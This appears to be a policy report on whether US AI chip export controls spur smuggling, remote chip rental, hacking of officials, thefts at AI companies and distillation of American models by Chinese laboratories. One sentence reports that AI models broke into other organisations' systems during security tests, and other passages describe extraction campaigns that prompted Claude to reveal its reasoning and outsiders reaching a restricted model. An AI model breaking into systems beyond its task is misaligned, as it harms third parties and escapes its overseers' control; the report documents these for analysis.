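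Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted outside China, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave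 a central estimate of 700,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both draw on some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also based the assumed detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found roughly 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, but nobody has shown publicly that those remaining processors, about 50,000, went to China.

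Customs records are another way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. The mismatch makes sense because selling these chips is legal in China, so smugglers have more to hide from officials in Malaysia.

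Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's central estimates of smuggled computing power are 159,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS thought these made up about a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year.

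Some smuggled chips have apparently reached DeepSeek, a leading laboratory. The House committee cites a report that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips, and a senior American official later confirmed to Reuters that it was using such chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his statement with a market in Shenzhen where vendors openly sell H100s.

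### Renting chips abroad

A company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models back to China, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by Fortune (2025). Model weights are easy to carry home, and easy to steal, because the files are small.

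The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese companies used domestic chips largely for less demanding work, such as answering users' questions. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, all from one rental arrangement, would equal about 90,000 H100s at the conversion rate implied by Epoch AI's figures. That is nearly a fifth of the computing power that smugglers may have brought into China in 2025, and about 120 times what the November 2026 rule now lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese companies without a licence.

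The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how buyers accumulate and use computing power over time. These limits are harder to enforce than blocking shipments, because a data centre can take on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrive, and that customer may use a front company, as smugglers do.

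### What happens when these routes close

A single restriction leaves buyers other ways to get chips, so the predicted increase in theft should appear mainly when governments close several routes at once. The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to do this, but it is too recent to have produced results.

The best earlier test is the temporary restriction on Nvidia's H20, which had complied with the previous rules. The United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. During those months smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites, and grey-market demand seemed to fall afterwards. This suggests buyers can switch from legal to smuggled chips within weeks. But the most sought-after smuggled chip was the much more powerful B200, which had recently become available,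 so some of the trade would probably have happened anyway.

The phishing campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry overlapped with those months but began in March, before the restriction. The H20 episode is therefore better evidence that controls lead to smuggling than that they lead to theft of secrets. If renting becomes harder, companies will probably turn first to smuggling and distillation, which need less skill than breaking into a well-protected laboratory. A jump in attempted thefts of weights immediately after November 2026 would more likely have another cause, since such operations can take months to prepare.

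Smugglers and hackers are also different people. A broker who can no longer ship servers through Malaysia could not copy a frontier model instead. For stricter controls to cause more theft, Chinese laboratories would have to hire hackers, recruit insiders or persuade the state to steal for them. China's intelligence services may already be trying as hard as they can, in which case stricter controls would not increase their efforts much.

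A crackdown on smuggling would weaken the alternatives to theft, but it would also make stolen weights less useful. A thief can run a stolen model on smuggled chips in China, out of sight of any foreign operator. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is nearly 400 times the roughly 750 chips that the November rule allows a data centre to offer Chinese companies. A crackdown on renting, by contrast, would not reduce the stock of chips inside China.

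### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to the research group C4ADS (2026), which found Megaspeed's ownership opaque and possibly linked to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, suspecting that chips were being diverted to China. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with the Singaporean authorities, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of customers it would not supply. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described the case in November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

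Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large chip shipments for eight months after Nvidia's decision. Nvidia replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission, and Megaspeed says it complies with all laws.

In the same case, American intelligence memos alleged that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Megaspeed's then chief executive to target and influence the head of Nvidia. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites a CNN report that intercepted communications had led Secretary of State Marco Rubio to send senior officials a classified memo. But officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. China's foreign ministry called the claims "entirely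 groundless".

If the allegation were true, the aim would have been to influence a supplier and perhaps, through him, the export rules. Controls could increase espionage in this way without any theft of technology, because a government that depends on another country's licensing decisions has reason to find out what those decisions will be and to try to change them.

### Intrusions against officials

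Hackers linked to China have repeatedly accessed the communications of people who make American policy on China. The best-documented case began in May 2023, when a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China and a member of Congress among the victims.

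When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to sign their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it also open government mailboxes. The State Department noticed the break-in because it had paid extra for detailed access logs. At the time of the review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

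The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The board describes the purpose as espionage, but the link to export controls is an inference. Raimondo's department includes BIS, which was then working on the stricter chip rules it issued that October. Advance knowledge of such a rule could help Chinese companies stockpile chips or set up front companies in countries the rule wouldn't cover. But the other victims dealt with China policy much more broadly, and China would have wanted to read their mail even without chip controls.

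In December 2024 the Treasury Department told Congress of another breach, which it attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. They had stolen a key from BeyondTrust, a company that provided remote technical support, and used it to reach employees' workstations and unclassified documents. Press reports said the hackers had targeted the offices that administer financial sanctions and review foreign investments. Those offices' decisions affect Chinese companies, but neither office writes the chip rules.

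In July 2025 hackers emailed trade groups, law firms and government agencies in the name of John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, asking for comments on proposed sanctions against China. Opening the attached draft law installed spying software, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT41 Hackers* (2025). The article attributes the emails to APT41, a hacking group linked to China, but names no organisation that lost data. China's embassy objected to accusations made without solid evidence.

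The committee believed, based on the targets, timing and methods, that the hackers wanted to influence American policy and gain an advantage in negotiations. SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* (2025) points out that the emails coincided with trade talks in Sweden, which led to an extension of a tariff truce. The hackers may therefore have been more interested in tariffs than in chips. In January 2025 hackers had also tried to steal committee staff's passwords by posing in emails as a Chinese maker of port cranes that the committee had investigated the year before.

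Together, these cases are good evidence that China spies on American trade and foreign policy, but weak evidence that stricter chip controls increased the spying. They do show that enforcement creates new secrets to protect. As BIS learns more about customers, shipments and suspected front companies, a smuggler could learn more from its files.

### How a chip could prove its location

Investigators now usually rely on shipping records, informants or site visits to learn that a chip has disappeared. The leading proposal for the tracking in the Chip Security Act is to locate a chip by timing how long a message takes to travel.

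A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret internal key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away, and a smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster.

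IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers such methods the most promising. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, found them more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining them with a small number of inspections, which would help with chips that cannot respond because they are switched off or still in a crate. Lohn told Congress's China commission that tracking has drawbacks and smugglers may find ways around it, but that the value of the chips probably justifies some sacrifices.

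The secret key is a weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract it. A smuggler could then leave a device with the key in Malaysia to answer the landmark while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips in small tests, but those tests don't show how well it would work for millions of chips or against someone trying to imitate one.

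Location checks also don't show who is renting a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checking where a chip is from checking who uses it and for what. A chip in a Malaysian data centre could train a model for a Chinese company and still pass every location check.

### The dispute over new weaknesses

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to discuss the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator published no technical proof. Nvidia denied the accusation, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

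A location check in which a chip only responds to a timing message reveals roughly where the chip is, but a chip that accepts remote shutdown commands could let an attacker disable a whole data centre. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance, but a company's database of where the world's AI chips are would still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

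Opponents fear that a required tracking mechanism would contain flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with a built-in way for the police to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison is imperfect because Clipper gave the government access to conversations, while a location check needs no access to the user's data. But both depend on keys and software that must stay secure for years, and the Microsoft break-in shows how much damage one stolen signing key can do.

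A closer precedent is the February 2022 attack on Nvidia, in which the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. The group threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed a limit it had built into some of its graphics cards to make them less useful for mining cryptocurrency. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employee passwords and some company information. The group also leaked certificates that Nvidia used to sign its software, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look genuine.

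A restriction built into a chip gave Lapsus$, a criminal gang, something to demand, though the gang may have cared more about money and attention than about the limit. The manufacturer was a more useful target than any single card. Chip tracking would give smugglers and foreign intelligence services a similar reason to attack Nvidia, because the company's signing keys could help them forge the location of many chips at once.

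The risk depends partly on how much of the tracking system is new. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) described an optional software update that uses the chips' existing confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip is processing it. Less could go wrong with this update than with a new circuit. In late November 2026, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits. Nvidia and other companies had previously argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible.

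Tracking could also reduce China's legal purchases of American chips. Beijing already suspects that these chips contain hidden controls, and a visible location check might strengthen its preference for domestic ones. Chinese companies that still want Nvidia's chips might then pay more for smuggled ones sold before the requirement took effect, or for chips with disabled tracking.

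## Known thefts and leaks at AI companies

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights has become public, though a Chinese laboratory with enough smuggled chips could run a stolen American model. Alper reported for Reuters in October 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of weights of any kind are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have described many cases of distillation by Chinese companies.

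Alper was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who represents Silicon Valley. Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) describes similar letters that senators had sent to nine companies in April, with answers due by 20 May. The senators asked, among other things, how many Chinese nationals had access to the weights. No company appears to have published its answers to either request.

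The table lists the main incidents that have become public, sorted by what got out.

| What got out | Company | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | NovelAI | October 2022 | Intruders broke into the company's code repositories |
| Weights | Meta | March 2023 | Someone posted the LLaMA models online |
| Weights | Mistral | January 2024 | A customer's employee posted an older model |
| Code | Anthropic | March 2026 | The company published the source of Claude Code by mistake |
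| Documents | Google | 2022–2023 | An engineer, Linwei Ding, copied them |
| Documents | OpenAI | Early 2023 | A hacker got into an internal forum |
| Documents | xAI | 2025 | An engineer copied them before moving to OpenAI, according to xAI |
| Mixed data | Mercor, a supplier to AI companies | 2026 | Hackers got in through a compromised open-source tool |
| Access | Anthropic | April 2026 | Outsiders reached the restricted model Mythos through a supplier |

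In April 2026, the House China committee held a hearing on what Select Committee Democrats (2026) described as a campaign to acquire frontier AI "despite U.S. export controls". Few of the incidents in this section fit that description. Most seem to have been caused by people changing jobs, sharing files or making mistakes.

### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the files on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, with little effect, and two US senators demanded an explanation. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

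No export rule covered model weights at the time, and the Diffusion Rule of 2025 would not have applied to LLaMA either. Meta trained the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations in total, which is less than a hundredth of the rule's threshold.

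On 6 October 2022, intruders stole the image model of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images. The theft happened one day before the first American chip controls, so the controls cannot have been the reason. The files soon circulated among hobbyists. The model was a refined version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, blamed its leak on an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. All three leaks are known only because the weights ended up on the open internet, and someone who wanted to use a model secretly would not have posted it there.

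### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of technology for training models rather than a model itself. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run AI efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

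The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment covers model weights.

Prosecutors' count of the allegedly stolen files rose from more than 500 in March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, to more than 1,000 a year later. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives a final figure of 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. At trial, the jury had to assess just over a hundred of these documents.

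Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and contained the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

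On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded a much smaller set of files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

About three days later, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing as its chief executive. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

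In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which under American law requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. The prosecution relied heavily on what Ding did in late 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* mentions that he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and planned to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

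Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He had told prosecutors in June that he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April 2023 from what Ding did that September or October. A count of economic espionage convictions would therefore have included Ding in early 2026 and excluded him by the autumn, although the facts of the theft had not changed.

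On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

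In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for capital.

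Ding made his first upload four and a half months before the chip rules of October 2022, so those rules cannot have prompted it. They were in force for about 60 per cent of the period of his main uploads. They may also have made his business plan more attractive, because a country short of good chips benefits from software that gets more work out of each one. Zhisuan promised a platform "suited to China's national conditions", and in his application to the Shanghai programme Ding raised the prospect of computing infrastructure on a par with the rest of the world.

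But Ding wrote both documents in late 2023, a year and a half after he started copying files, so they are weak evidence of why he started. The judge raised the same objection to the espionage charges. Ambition is enough to explain the theft. The Wire China (2026), which attended the trial, portrays Ding as hoping to become a successful entrepreneur. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

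Export controls did play a part in the investigation. The Commerce Department investigated Ding alongside the FBI. Its export enforcement office helps run a strike force on sensitive technology that Commerce and the Justice Department set up only a year before his arrest. Tighter controls can therefore increase the number of known thefts simply by bringing in more investigators.

### Lost documents and code

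In July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The company's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If so, chip controls had nothing to do with the intrusion. But OpenAI did not inform the FBI, so the public has only the company's judgement of who the hacker was.

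In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI also sued OpenAI. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it did not allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new one. Both companies are American and can buy the same chips, so the dispute looks like ordinary competition for staff and ideas, much like the TSMC case in Taiwan.

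On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. An update included a file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the program's source, which did not include model weights. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the software and asked websites to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded the code. Export controls did not cause the mistake, although restrictions on Anthropic's products may have made the code more interesting to developers who could not legally use them.

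The breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models and handles data for several of the companies that build them, may have exposed more. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes, including personal information about job candidates, and that Meta paused its work with Mercor. Four terabytes is more than the weights of Kimi K3 would take up. The article attributes the attack to Lapsus$, which is also the name of the gang that tried to extort Nvidia in 2022. This makes money a likelier motive than a shortage of American chips, but the hackers could still have sold some of the data to a buyer with other motives.

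### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to a small group of companies. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access the same day. One of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group also used information from the Mercor breach. They reportedly used the model for simple jobs such as building websites, partly to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

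A day after Bloomberg reported the access, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. It had found no sign that the problem extended beyond a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic has not announced a final result. The group could send Mythos questions, but there is no indication that it obtained the weights.

These users got around Anthropic's own restriction. The government's directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came two months later, so an export control did not cause the incident. The incident still somewhat supports Lohn's argument that withholding a model gives outsiders a reason to seek access to it, since the users apparently wanted to try a model they were not allowed to have.

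### What the lack of known thefts can show

Ding's case shows how long it can take a company to find traces that someone has copied its files. Google logged its employees' file transfers but took more than nineteen months to discover his first upload. Even after catching him with other files, Google uncovered the main theft only three weeks later, when it learned that he had publicly presented his start-up at an investor conference. A spy would have had no start-up to promote and no reason to appear there.

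Companies that discover a theft may prefer to keep it quiet because disclosure can alarm customers and investors, invite lawsuits and show the intruder what the victim knows. In April 2023, OpenAI told its employees about that year's intrusion but did not tell the public, since the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of it from press reports fifteen months later.

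The law does not always require companies to disclose thefts either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), senators asked the nine companies in April 2026 whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats. The senators apparently did not assume that such policies existed.

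Companies sometimes report embarrassing incidents voluntarily. In the summer of 2026, several disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The Next Web points out that the companies reported every one of these incidents themselves and that no regulator had caught any.

Intelligence services might know of thefts that the victims have missed, for instance from intercepted messages or a source inside a foreign laboratory, but publishing that knowledge could expose the source. Congress's account of the subject is also partly secret, because a joint report on Chinese AI models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November has a classified annex.

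The absence of a public case is still some evidence against a large number of thefts. If each successful theft of frontier weights had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none had become public would be 80 per cent after one theft, 64 per cent after two and about 11 per cent after ten. Ten thefts would therefore be unlikely, but one or two could easily have gone unnoticed. If controls had doubled the number of thefts from one to two, the public record would probably look the same.

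The scale of the reported distillation suggests that Chinese AI companies do not have the weights of the best American models. A company with the weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, and would have little need to collect them through customer accounts. This is weaker evidence about China's intelligence services, which could keep a stolen model for their own hacking operations without sharing it with a commercial laboratory.

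## Copying models through their answers

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the company that owns the model supplies the answers used to copy it. This makes it something between buying and stealing. Known theft of American AI has grown enormously since 2024 if distillation counts as theft, but far less if only the copying of secret files does.

### From questions to a second model

A laboratory first needs accounts, and Chinese laboratories often get them through "transfer stations", resellers that pass customers' questions to American models using accounts and servers elsewhere. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), many of these servers are in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the leading reseller of access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has made more than 50,000 sales. When Anthropic closes one account, the reseller replaces it with another. Anthropic's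 *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of ordinary customers.

The laboratory then sends questions in bulk about the skills it wants, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Reuters found an early example in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

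The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts at tasks, and training then reinforces whatever earned a high grade. Laboratories also use American models to create practice tasks and remove errors from existing data.

The most valuable answers include the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model trained on them can learn the method as well as the result. American companies mostly hide this reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

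### What the copy lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas someone who distils it, by training a "student" model on its answers, gets only a sample of its behaviour. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original technique, from 2015, trained the student on the probabilities the teacher model assigned to its possible outputs. Commercial services don't reveal the information this requires, so the student has to learn from the finished text.

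Training on a model's answers can still transfer much of its ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent and a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, they scored 71.5 and 62.1 per cent. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 and 33.8 per cent on the two tests. DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all its reasoning, so a laboratory copying a closed model would probably do worse.

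Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, is harder to replace with copied answers. The student model has to make its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power at this stage. Lambert adds that a particular teacher model's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that researchers can't easily predict this.

Safeguards are also unlikely to survive the copying, according to Anthropic. Nor can a distiller copy a model that its owner keeps entirely in-house.

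### The campaigns that companies have described

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a 10 June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives the figures as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

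The last column of the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert did for the February figures.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought | Possible volume in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers on censored topics | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
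| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step tasks | 288 to 720 billion |

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter, but that the MiniMax and Moonshot totals could noticeably improve a model. For comparison, his institute used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. Volume is a crude measure, though. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, close to the top of DeepSeek's range, can be enough to distil R1 into a smaller model.

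The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily exceed that, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. Anthropic says it detected such campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same question, shared payment methods or acted at the same times.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", based partly on internet addresses and on request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying logs. It also competes with the accused companies and supports chip controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Other companies have also reported such campaigns. OpenAI complained to the House China committee the same month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google described a campaign of more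 than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

### The September 2026 advisory

The American government made its own accusation in a White House memo in April and added details in a joint advisory on 8 September. In the advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI). They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

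SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises allegations that StepFun pooled its employees' subscriptions and spread requests across them, that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million is also alleged to be misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring that data.

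The dates limit some of these claims. Several of the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out months after it first released V3 and R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for only about three weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 20 July, because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for most of June. Its answers could have shaped the final stages of training, but are unlikely to have shaped the long first stage, which gives a model most of its knowledge.

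The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory. The accusations are therefore of industrial espionage at most, not economic espionage by a state. A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

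### Scarce chips and closed accounts

Chip controls give Chinese laboratories a clear reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can reuse the answer to one expensive query repeatedly in training. Lambert points out that a company with more money than chips can buy answers from an American model and in effect use the American company's chips. He thinks this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

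Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the best models with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation let a laboratory get the same results with a quarter of the computing power, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a factor of two and a half.

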